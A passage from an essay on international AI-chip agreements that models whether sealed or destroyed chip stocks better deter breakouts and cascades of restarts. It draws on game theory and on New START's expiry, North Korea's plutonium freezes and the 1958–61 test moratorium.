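The previous section treated control as a single gamble that both states share. Suppose instead that each state's system can fail separately, and that each has a probability p of staying under control. If p is 90%, one racer brings a 10% risk of disaster and two racers bring 19%. As before, let W be what a state loses by coming second and L what everyone loses in a disaster. If B stays out, its expected loss is

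p·W + (1 − p)·L.

If B matches A and thereby saves the whole of W, its expected loss is

(1 − p²)·L.

Matching is better for B only when W is greater than (1 − p)·L. If p is 90%, coming second would have to be more than a tenth as bad as the disaster. A government might think it was if it expected A to dominate it permanently, but might not if it expected the disaster to kill everyone. In practice the two risks would overlap, since both states would probably use similar methods, and the more they overlap, the less risk B adds by racing.

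This makes B's threat least credible when B is most afraid of the technology. That would not matter if A were equally afraid, because A would then have little wish to start. The danger arises when B is afraid but A thinks it can control the system and expects B to hold back.

### Whether the first state believes it will be matched

The reply to all this is that deterrence doesn't require B to enjoy the race, or even to be sure of entering it. A only has to think that B probably will. Let q be the probability that A gives to being matched, V the value to A of an unmatched restart, and K the cost to A of ending up in a matched race. A has a reason to start only if

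(1 − q)·V > q·K.

If V is three times K, a q of more than 75% is enough to deter A. If A never starts, neither state risks losing control.

Sealed stocks probably raise q. If the chips are in a warehouse, B's government can respond within weeks, at modest cost, by cutting the seals. If B has to rebuild its chip industry first, A can hope that B will lose interest or that a new government will cancel the programme. The agreement could help by stating in advance when B may reopen its stock. Michael O'Hanlon argued in a piece for Brookings (2012) that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules of this kind for the major powers. B could also arrange for its stock to reopen automatically after a confirmed breakout, but a false alarm would then restart the race by itself.

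Haste is less of a problem with chips than with warheads if the race is long. In *Arms and Influence*, as Isegoria quotes it, Schelling defined stability partly as "the safety in waiting". If A needed another eleven months, B could safely spend two weeks checking an alarm, and A, knowing this, would have less reason to fear a panicked response. If A needed only six weeks, those two weeks would be a third of the race, and B would be under the sort of pressure Schelling described. Equal sealed stocks therefore deter better if the forbidden capability needs a very large amount of computing, but nobody knows whether it does.

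Schelling also thought that two states rushing to rearm might avoid an attack by agreeing to build small deterrent forces together, under the inspectors who had been policing disarmament. A and B could similarly agree to reopen equal parts of their stocks under inspection. This might restore a tolerable balance with warheads, but with chips it would mean a slower race, which would help only if the two states used the time to make their systems safer.

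Ford is not persuaded that virtual arsenals could keep a world without nuclear weapons stable. He calls such a world "notably unstable on its own terms", though he adds that it should be compared with the real alternatives rather than with perfect peace. He also suspects that the problem might disappear, because rivals would probably not accept the arrangement until they trusted each other much more, and by then they might not need it. Mazarr disagrees, because he thinks the advantage of virtual arsenals is that states could adopt them without first becoming friends.

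Mazarr's view may fit AI better than it fits nuclear weapons. Two hostile governments could agree to stop because both feared losing control of the technology, even if neither trusted the other. But that fear would also make their threats to race hard to believe.

Ford was more confident that the idea could help in a smaller way. A country that can make new warheads needs fewer of them in reserve, so its government can accept deeper cuts while it still has some weapons in service. A sealed stock of chips could do something similar for an AI agreement. A government that refused to shred two million chips might agree to lock them up, and might then accept a lower limit on the chips it kept running. That limit would reduce AI development immediately, whether or not the stored chips deterred anyone.

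## How one restart can set off others

If equal stocks fail to deter A from restarting, other states besides B have to respond. Other countries have AI chips too, and a global agreement would have sealed or destroyed some of them. State C might tolerate A's restart but feel threatened enough to restart when B follows, and C's restart might then lead D to do the same.

### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), models such chains mathematically, with riots as the main example. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of zero will start rioting unprompted. Most people wait, partly because the police are less likely to catch any one person in a large riot.

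A state's threshold is the number of other states that must restart before it will. In an agreement among five states, the first to restart can expect sanctions from the other four, while the last has no one left to sanction it and has to worry about four rivals that have already restarted.

Suppose A, B, C, D and E have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A restarts unprompted. B was waiting for one restart, so it follows. C was waiting for two, so it restarts next, and then D and E do the same until all five have restarted. If B's threshold were 2 instead of 1, A would still restart, but the others would all be waiting for at least two restarts, so none of them would follow.

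The two groups differ only in how easily B is alarmed, which raises the average threshold from 2 to just 2.2. Yet an outsider would probably conclude that the first five states never believed in the agreement and that the second group had four loyal members and one rogue. Granovetter warned against this kind of inference, and joked that newspapers would blame one riot on a crowd of radicals and the other on a single troublemaker.

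For larger groups, he wrote the rule as an equation. If r is the share of the group that has already joined and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower, F(r) is also the share that will have joined one step later. The process stops when F(r) = r. The spread of the thresholds can matter as much as their average. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does if it is just over.

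Thresholds also change when governments do. If each of the five states was equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 4, there would be a 33% chance that none restarts, a 13% chance that exactly one does and a 41% chance that all five do. The same five states could therefore get through one crisis without any restarts and all restart in the next, even if the agreement stayed the same.

The simple model is clearly wrong to count every restart equally for AI chips. Granovetter suggested giving friends' behaviour double weight, and the same method works for powerful states. If A is the United States and its restart counts as two, the thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 no longer keep the other states from restarting. B and C restart at once, and D and E follow. A small state's restart might hardly count if the two leading powers can suppress it, as Scher and colleagues expect.

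B's caution may not last long, either. Suppose that B and C, while waiting for a second restart, each have a 5% chance every month of restarting anyway because of a false alarm or an impulsive leader. There is a 71% chance that at least one of them restarts within a year, and then everyone follows. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found a similar effect when they revisited Granovetter's model: a little randomness in individual behaviour made cascades less sensitive to small gaps in the thresholds. That helps people organising a protest, but here the agreement had survived because of such a gap.

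Sealed stocks probably lower thresholds, for the same reasons they make B's threat to respond more credible. Destroying the chips would also reduce the number of states that could take part, because most states can't make advanced chips and would have to find a supplier first.

### Two reluctant states

Granovetter's rioters respond to people who are already rioting. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows how fear can also start an arms race before anyone has begun to arm. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows how much arming would hurt it, whether financially, politically or morally, but not how much it would hurt the other.

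Let k be a government's cost of arming, g what it gains by arming alone, and h what it loses if only its rival arms. If neither arms, both get zero. If a government thinks its rival will arm with probability s, it can expect (1 − s)·g − k from arming and −s·h from holding back. Arming is therefore better when

k < (1 − s)·g + s·h.

As an illustration, suppose g is 0.4, h is 10, and k is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 5% of possible governments have k below 0.4 and will arm no matter what their rival does. The other 95% would prefer that nobody armed.

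But each government knows there is a 5% chance that its rival is determined to arm. Putting s = 5% into the formula gives 0.88, so the 11% of governments with a cost below 0.88 will now arm as a precaution. Their rivals can work this out too, and s = 11% raises the cutoff to about 1.46, which takes in 18% of governments. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and then 100%. The initial 5% chance is therefore enough to make two governments arm with certainty, even when both would rather stay unarmed.

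Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens, however rare the determined governments are, if for every possible k, the share of governments with costs below k, multiplied by h, is at least k. The chain can break if governments with low costs are scarce. If hardly any had costs between 0.4 and 2, the first step would raise the cutoff to 0.88 but add almost no governments, as with the gap left by B's higher threshold. The chain also needs uncertainty on both sides. If everyone knew one government's costs, and knew it was reluctant, there would be a peaceful outcome that both could rely on.

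Talking might help, although it is hard to see why at first. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful, and a claim that everyone makes tells nobody anything. Baliga and Sjöström's solution is an arrangement in which governments send different messages and none of them would do better by switching:

- Normal governments, which have high costs, say they are doves. They arm only if the other side says it is a hawk.
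- Very tough governments, which have the lowest costs, also say they are doves, and then arm.
- Fairly tough governments, which are in between, say they are hawks. They hold back if the other side says the same, and arm if it doesn't.

Surprisingly, two self-declared hawks end up at peace, because each has learned that the other is tough but not determined to arm. A determined government would have posed as a dove. A fairly tough government accepts more arms races in return for knowing what its rival will do, while a normal government would rather risk trusting a liar, provided that liars are rare. If they are rare enough, almost every meeting is between two normal governments, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

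Some governments that gamble on the other side's sincerity will lose. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's with no intention of keeping his word. They think both sides may have been sincere about the 1963 test ban treaty.

They also say that talks don't help if moving first brings a large advantage, because too many governments would then want to arm no matter what they heard. This could easily be true of AI. If a three-month lead were decisive, the advantage, g, would be enormous, and a summit wouldn't change anyone's mind. Talks also can't fix a faulty warning system, but inspectors at a warehouse might.

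Destroying the chips makes restarting more expensive for everyone. If every cost in the example rises by 1, the range runs from 1 to 9 and no government would arm unprovoked, so there would be no such government to set off fear in the others. Two governments that were each already convinced the other would arm would still arm, because even a cost of 9 is less than a loss of 10. Destruction could therefore stop suspicion from building up slowly but still fail to prevent a panic.

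The model fits a short race better than a long one because both governments in it choose at the same time. In a long race, B can wait for its inspectors' report and does not need to act on a 5% suspicion. If the race is short, or if B fears an attack on its own stock, B is much closer to the position that Baliga and Sjöström describe.

### How long a cascade takes

Neither model accounts for how long each step takes, but the strongest argument for destruction depends on that. Diplomacy or enforcement might stop a cascade at any point, and if each step takes longer, there are more chances to stop it.

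If these efforts succeed at a steady rate of 10% a month, the probability that a cascade is still going after t months is e^(−0.1t). In the example of five states with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, A restarts first, and each of the other four begins its restart once the previous state's chips are running. With sealed stocks, each restart takes the two months needed for reopening. Counting from when A's chips are running, the four restarts take eight months, and the probability that the cascade finishes is 0.45. If the states have destroyed their chips, each restart takes the 18 months that fabs need before their first deliveries. The four restarts then take six years, and the probability that the cascade finishes is below 0.001.

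I doubt the difference would be so large with real governments, because that assumes C does nothing during the 18 months B spends refitting its fabs. C would more likely start at the first sign of trouble, as would D and E, and their delays would then run at the same time.

| How the other four states respond | Sealed stocks | Destroyed stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Each waits until the previous state's chips are running | 8 months, 45% | 72 months, 0.07% |
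| Each begins one month after the previous state began | 6 months, 55% | 22 months, 11% |
| All begin at once | 2 months, 82% | 18 months, 17% |

The percentages are the chances that all five states end up with chips running. If everyone begins at once, that chance is about a fifth as high when stocks have been destroyed as when they are sealed. In the top row, it is less than a five-hundredth as high.

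The patient behaviour in the top row is also much less plausible after destruction. Waiting for proof puts a state two months behind if it has a sealed stock, but 18 months behind if it has to rebuild its fabs, which gives it a strong reason to start on suspicion alone. The fairest comparison may be 45% for patient states with sealed stocks against 17% for hasty states that have destroyed theirs.

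The 10% rate is a guess, and it could differ between the two rules. Sanctions on chipmaking equipment might stop a fab more easily than any measure could stop a warehouse from reopening. But a government that has spent a year and many billions on new fabs may be harder to dissuade than one that has only cut the seals on a warehouse.

Diplomats also need time to get started. If they could achieve nothing in the first three months, a cascade in which everyone began restarting sealed chips at once would finish before they could stop it. If the chips had been destroyed instead, the same cascade would still have 15 months to run and a 22% chance of finishing. Barriers to withdrawal could give diplomats some of that extra time when chips are sealed.

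### New START and its stored warheads

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It did not require them to destroy the warheads they took out of service, and both still had large reserves in storage when it expired.

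The United States has a larger reserve than Russia. *Life after New START*, a post on a blog about Russian nuclear forces, estimates that the United States could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to about 3,500. Kofman (2026), in *Running to Stand Still*, cites an estimate that Russia had 1,718 deployed. That is above New START's limit, largely because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Russia could add up to 60%, for a total of about 2,750.

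Some of this loading would be quick. Before the expiry, the Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* estimated that American bombers could take nearly 700 weapons very quickly, but submarines would have to return to port in turn. Kofman says Russia could load part of its force in days or months but would need several years to load all of it. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Fox News that Russia could move faster than the United States.

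The United States and Russia both had something like a sealed stock, and some experts expected them to use it. The Union of Concerned Scientists warned in *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race* that they could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks. The Federation of American Scientists predicted in *The Aftermath* that the two countries would distrust each other and plan for the worst.

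In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never officially followed up, according to The Moscow Times (2026). In January he said, "If it expires, it expires," and promised a better agreement. Just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A week later, Kofman treated the talks as a rumour and suspected that parts of the Trump administration didn't know what the others were doing.

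In the same weeks, the US arms control official Thomas DiNanno pointed out that America "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, later cited that readiness as the reason the treaty had lapsed. Sputnik is Russian state media and Gatilov had a motive to blame Washington, but his complaint shows how a rival can treat a reserve as evidence of bad intentions even while it is still in storage.

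A source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that by August there was no dialogue at all and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In September, the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In October, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) described American plans for new silos, though these are for a missile that will replace an older one. The United States test-fired a Minuteman III in November, the day before the Shenzhen summit. The Air Force said it had scheduled the test years earlier and that the test was "not in response to world events" (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*).

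There are no public reports up to early December of either side loading extra warheads onto its missiles on a large scale. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated in May that Russia had about 4,400 warheads in total, only slightly more than the year before. This evidence is weaker than it would have been a decade ago, because inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. Each government now depends on its own intelligence, and an extra warhead inside a missile is hard for satellites to detect.

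### China's part

China was never in New START and was building up its arsenal well before the treaty expired, so the expiry can't have caused the buildup. Mostly, the buildup influenced the expiry instead. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argued that extending the treaty would have been foolish given China's growth. It cited Trump's remark that China would have as many nuclear weapons as the United States in five years, and inferred that China was adding about 200 warheads a year, double the earlier rate. One line of a speech is weak evidence for that figure, but even under the older US estimate, China would pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

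Moscow seems much less worried. Kofman notes that 1,000 warheads would be negligible by Soviet standards. As with friends and strangers in Granovetter's model, the same build-up counts for more in Washington than in Moscow. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a full American response would start a three-way race and then prompt regional powers to build up too. So far, that sequence has not gone beyond its early steps.

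In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Trump said that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The omission could be a real shift or a courtesy to his guests.

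### What ten months can show

The quiet since February is evidence against the idea that two rivals with stored reserves will rush to use them as soon as the limits lapse. It is much weaker evidence about slower dangers. If there were an even chance each year that a race would begin, ten months would still pass without one 56% of the time. A full upload would also take years, so a government could already have decided on one with few visible signs so far.

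The reasons for restraint are also partly specific to nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States can already destroy each other, so an extra thousand warheads gains them little (in Baliga and Sjöström's terms, g is small). Kofman points out that a Russian upload wouldn't change the number of launchers the United States has to target, and he quotes the nuclear expert Frank Miller, who says the prospect "doesn't bother me one bit". A state that brought a million stored AI chips back into use could gain far more, at least until its rivals did the same.

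Putin's offer to keep the limits is weak evidence about his intentions. A reluctant government would have made it, and so would one that wanted to freeze the weapons it was struggling to build while it expanded others. Kofman suspects the second motive played some part, because New START never covered Russia's large arsenal of shorter-range nuclear weapons.

Some of the restraint may not last. Matt Korda, one of the researchers behind the estimates of Russia's arsenal, told Fox News that an arms race made no sense for Russia while its modernisation programmes were going badly and the war in Ukraine was using up its industrial capacity. Russia will still have the stored warheads if the war ends and its factories recover.

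## Collapse, rebuilding and a second collapse

The United States and Russia may yet negotiate a successor to New START. A and B could also rebuild an AI agreement after it collapses, but if they expect to, each has less to lose by breaking the first one.

### What a breakout costs if the agreement can return

Game theorists analyse this problem with a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can react to what happened earlier. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to A in every year that it holds. A values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit this year, and this number is its discount factor. If A breaks out, it makes a one-off gain of G, but it loses the agreement from the following year. If the agreement never returns, A loses

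0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9.

If the two states repair the agreement after three years, A loses only the first three terms, which add up to 2.4. A would therefore gain from a breakout worth 4 if it expected a repair after three years, but not if it expected the collapse to be permanent.

The collapse would have to last six years to deter that breakout. If A doesn't know when B will return to negotiations, the breakout is attractive when the chance of repair after one lost year is above about 14% a year. Impatient governments are even harder to deter. With a discount factor of 0.7, which might describe a leader who expects to lose office soon, A would lose only 2.3 even if the collapse were permanent.

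If inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, it would be dangerous for A and B to vow never to negotiate again after a breakout. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a similar problem in cartels. The firms in a cartel agree to produce less, which keeps the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price might mean that someone is cheating or just that demand is weak. In the model, the firms restrict their output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then compete normally for a fixed time before restricting it again.

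No firm in Green and Porter's model ever cheats, but weak demand still causes the cartel to break down from time to time. The firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if low prices didn't trigger one. A history of collapses and recoveries therefore doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules.

Chip inspectors would have similar trouble. A count might be 5,000 chips short because someone stole them or because a clerk entered one shipment twice. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a false alarm suspends the agreement. The suspension then has to last nine years to deter a breakout worth 4, rather than the six needed without false alarms, because states have less reason to protect an agreement that may fail by accident. With nine-year suspensions, the agreement is worth 7.8 to each state over the long run. It would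 be worth 6.9 if a single alarm ended it for good and 10 if false alarms never happened, so better inspections would help more than harsher threats.

Nine years is also a long time for two governments to stay out of an agreement that both want back. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, were sceptical of punishments that hurt the innocent player as well as the guilty one. After a breach, the innocent player has good reason to suggest forgetting it. The cheater can expect this, so the threat no longer deters cheating. Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation that is worse for both than another situation the same plan could produce.

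Their solution is a punishment that the innocent player prefers to cooperation. In their example, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 3 and its victim gets −1. After A cheats, it has to cooperate for a while as B cheats. B now gets 3 instead of 2, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. A accepts −1 because refusing would restart the punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of punishment is enough to deter cheating, since A gains 1 by cheating and then loses 3 in the next round, which is 2.7 after discounting. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a faulty step in the proof of the general theorem, but the theorem still holds.

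Copying this punishment exactly would let B do forbidden computing while A stood by, which would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. But A could accept a different penalty, such as destroying 200,000 of its sealed chips or funding the inspections in both countries. B would benefit from either and would have little reason to waive it. If the sealed chips had already been destroyed, A would have less to forfeit, and the penalty would have to come from the chips it was still allowed to use. B's threat to reopen its own stock is much closer to the kind of threat that Farrell and Maskin distrust, at least if a race endangers both states.

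### What carries over from one round to the next

In these models, a repaired agreement is as good as the original, but in practice A and B would start the second round with whatever they had gained or lost during the collapse.

Trained models would be among the hardest things to take back, because nobody can prove that no copy survives. If A ran its million reopened chips for four months before agreeing to stop, it would have done about 42% of the computing it needed. If it secretly kept the partly trained model, its next race with sealed chips would take less than eight months instead of 12.

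Research progress would carry over into a new agreement too. A collapse would probably end the restrictions on AI research, and people wouldn't forget what they had learned in the meantime. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would let members change its computing limits after it takes effect, so a rebuilt agreement could at least tighten them.

Chips could also disappear while the inspectors were away. When the inspectors returned, they would have to start a new inventory and rely partly on the owner's explanation for any missing chips. A hidden reserve would also matter more by then. If the computing needed to reach the forbidden capability fell by two-thirds each year for two years, 100,000 hidden H100s would reach it in 11 months instead of eight years.

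Fabs that had reopened could deliver chips sooner the next time, unless the states closed them again. Each government would also be more suspicious of the other, which in Baliga and Sjöström's model makes reluctant governments more likely to arm. Suspicion might shorten B's response lag, because B would need less convincing that A was serious. A faster response would reduce the gains from a breakout, but it would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

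Some of what a rebuilt agreement inherits from the first could be useful. Inspectors would know the sites and the people, and a near disaster might convince some governments of a danger they had not taken seriously.

### The second race between A and B

A and B can rebuild the agreement only if neither has yet reached the forbidden capability. If both raced from the start of the collapse, they would have about 12 months to negotiate if the chips had been stored under seal, and about 38 months if they had been destroyed. Storage therefore leaves less time to reach a second agreement, unless the governments stop the first race early.

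Suppose they do stop it early. A backs down after a few weeks and neither state trains anything large, but the talks take two years and AI research continues freely. At the threefold rate, the computing needed falls from 10²⁸ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²⁷. A and B then seal or destroy the same number of chips as before. The table shows the race length in months and how a further two-year gap before a third round would change it. The last column assumes the fabs are already making other products and need six months, rather than 18, to deliver AI chips.

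| Round | Sealed stocks | Destroyed stocks, fabs closed | Destroyed stocks, fabs running |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 38 | 26 |
| Second | 3 | 25 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 20 | 8 |

If B still took three months to decide to respond in the second round, A could finish with its sealed chips only days after that decision. Destroying the chips would give B much more time, but if the fabs closed during the first agreement and reopened during the collapse, the second race would last 13 months instead of 25. Negotiators should therefore try to keep the fabs closed, or close them again, even while they disagree about everything else.

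A rebuilt storage agreement could restore the original 12 months, but each state would have to cut its sealed stock to a ninth of its size, about 110,000 chips. Governments that had chosen storage to keep their chips would then have to destroy almost 90% of them.

The threefold rate may be too fast for this example. It reflects years when researchers had plenty of chips for experiments, and they would have fewer if most of the stock stayed switched off. But AI systems now do some of the research, which could push the rate up.

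### North Korea's freezes and restarts

North Korea has frozen and restarted its plutonium programme several times. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. Workers take out the spent fuel rods, let them cool and dissolve them in a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium. In the early 1990s North Korea had such a plant at Yongbyon, along with a small reactor that could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. It was also building two much larger reactors. Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* puts their planned output at 56 kg and 220 kg a year.

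In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze these plants and eventually dismantle them. According to NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, it also agreed to help find a safe way to store its spent fuel. In return, it would get fuel oil, two modern power reactors and better relations.

Alvarez, a US official who visited Yongbyon that November, describes thousands of spent fuel rods corroding in a murky pool (Alvarez, 2003). Together with damaged rods in a dry pit, they held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six weapons. American contractors and North Korean workers later cleaned the rods and sealed them in steel containers, with tags for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The work was finished in October 1997 and cost about $20 million.

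The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which is another way to make bomb material, and in November it suspended the fuel oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korea cut the seals on the spent fuel on 22 December and those at the reprocessing plant over the next two days, then told the inspectors to leave. The last two were due to go on 31 December, 19 days after North Korea's request. By 26 December, workers had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002).

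The reactor restarted in January 2003, which surprised many analysts. Months later, Alvarez still expected a slow startup because the terms of the freeze would have made repairs difficult. But Braun, Hecker and colleagues (2016) report in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* that the reactor's director told American visitors his staff had kept maintaining it. Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited North Korea in seven consecutive years.

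North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the sealed fuel by June. In October the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said there was no evidence of this, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003). The following January, American visitors saw that the fuel pool was empty. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* estimates that the rods would have yielded 25–30 kg of plutonium. That is at least two and a half times what North Korea is thought to have separated before the freeze.

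North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. In February 2007 it agreed with the United States and four other countries to shut Yongbyon down again, and the reactor stopped in July. This time American experts supervised "disablement", which they hoped would make a restart take 12 months. Workers moved furnaces, tanks and lathes from the fuel factory into storage. They also cut two of the four steam lines into the reprocessing plant and severed the reactor's outer cooling loop. On 27 June 2008 they blew up its cooling tower.

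Reversible disablement gave North Korea something to bargain with. In September 2008, during disputes over verification and the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, North Korea took some equipment out of storage and threatened to resume reprocessing. The United States removed the country from the list in October, and the equipment was back in storage by November. This looks a little like Green and Porter's temporary price wars, except that only one side stopped cooperating and the other made a concession to get it to resume.

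The next breakdown was more serious. After the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 25 April that the reprocessing plant was running again. It later said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods from the latest fuel load by the end of August, which would have given it another 7–8 kg of plutonium. Estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service together imply four and a half to six months for reprocessing the rods, so disablement had slowed the work only slightly, if at all.

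The reactor itself stayed off until August 2013. In 2010 Hecker told its chief engineer that many people in the West thought it would never run again. The engineer smiled and answered, "that's what they said in 2003". When the reactor restarted, it drew cooling water from a pump house built for a new reactor nearby. Braun and colleagues suspect, but aren't sure, that the missing cooling tower explains some of the four-year delay. North Korea may also have been concentrating on uranium by then.

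| Asset | What happened to it | What North Korea got back |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | sealed by 1997 | 25–30 kg of plutonium, about six months after cutting the seals |
| Small reactor | shut down but maintained from 1994 | running again within about two months |
| Reprocessing plant | reversibly disabled in 2007–08 | another 7–8 kg within about four months |
| Cooling tower | demolished in 2008 | replaced by other cooling in 2013 |
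| Two larger reactors | left unfinished from 1994 | nothing except spare fuel |

The two larger reactors would have provided about 98% of the planned plutonium output. The director said the one at Yongbyon had been within a year of completion in 1994, though the Congressional Research Service thinks both were years away. Nobody maintained them during the freeze. In 2005 the director still hoped to finish the Yongbyon reactor, but a year later his workers were scraping rust off the steel, and in 2010 Hecker's group saw it being torn down. The freeze did its most lasting damage to these two reactors, which nobody had yet agreed to demolish, even though the sealed fuel had looked like the more urgent danger in 1994.

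North Korea had made 12,000 fuel rods for the unfinished reactor, about 10% longer than those for the small reactor but otherwise very similar. South Korea tried to buy them in January 2009, but the North apparently asked far too high a price. North Korea later used some of them to complete the fuel load for the 2013 restart. For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be destroying the chips but forgetting the spare memory and networking equipment.

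Problems from earlier rounds also carried over into each new one. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea unloaded the reactor so hastily in May 1994 that inspectors could no longer work out the fuel's history. The 2002 collapse interrupted the records again. In 2008 North Korea declared 30.8 kg of separated plutonium, or about 38 kg including what was still in spent fuel, according to NTI. Some outside estimates went as high as 50 kg. The negotiators couldn't agree on how to check the declaration, partly because North Korea rejected sampling at its nuclear sites, and the talks stalled that December. By then, North Korea had no intention of letting anyone inspect the warheads it had made.

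The 2007 agreement also left out uranium enrichment. In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a new plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which could make 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if reconfigured for weapons. The plant stood in a building that had held the fuel-rod factory, part of another route to a bomb. Disabling that factory had helped make room for the centrifuges.

A third agreement, announced on 29 February 2012, suspended enrichment at Yongbyon along with nuclear and long-range missile tests. It collapsed after a satellite launch in April. The first freeze had lasted eight years, the second about two, and this one less than two months. Three agreements with one government can't establish a rule, especially since North Korea had tested bombs in between and had less to gain from promising not to build them. The small reactor also kept stopping and starting. Satellite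 images showed it running periodically at reduced power in January 2016, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *Yongbyon Development Page*. The IAEA later reported no signs of operation from December 2018 until July 2021, when it restarted.

North Korea's experience partly fits the repeated-game argument. After breaking the first freeze, it didn't have to do penance, but received another offer of fuel oil and eventually came off the terrorism list. But this doesn't show that it broke the freeze because it expected a better deal later. The United States had already stopped the oil, and North Korea may have wanted a bomb more than anything an agreement could offer. In the model's terms, G may have been above 9, in which case even a permanent collapse would not have deterred it.

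### The nuclear test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 also collapsed, but its replacement lasted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

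The Soviet Union, which had been preparing in secret, announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. Over the next two months or so it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet test, but it needed almost eight months, until the following April, to resume testing in the atmosphere.

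President Kennedy said in a televised address in March 1962 that he would not offer another moratorium without inspections. He also rejected the idea of staying ready to test during a moratorium, because the best scientists wouldn't keep working on an experiment that might never happen. If he was right, a sealed stock of chips could lose much of its value as a deterrent even while the hardware still worked, because the engineers who knew how to use it would gradually leave.

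The three governments nevertheless signed a new agreement in August 1963, less than two years after the collapse. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so negotiators no longer had to agree on how many inspections an underground ban would need. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards: continued underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better detection of violations. Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

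Underground testing largely answered Kennedy's objection of the year before, because scientists could keep their skills fresh through work the treaty permitted. The readiness safeguard probably also made a surprise Soviet resumption of banned tests less attractive. How much that mattered is unclear, because the Soviet Union could learn most of what it wanted from underground tests and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides. The safeguards were more clearly useful in Washington, where they helped win over people who might otherwise have blocked the treaty. This supports Ford's view that a government will accept tighter limits if it keeps some ability to reverse them.

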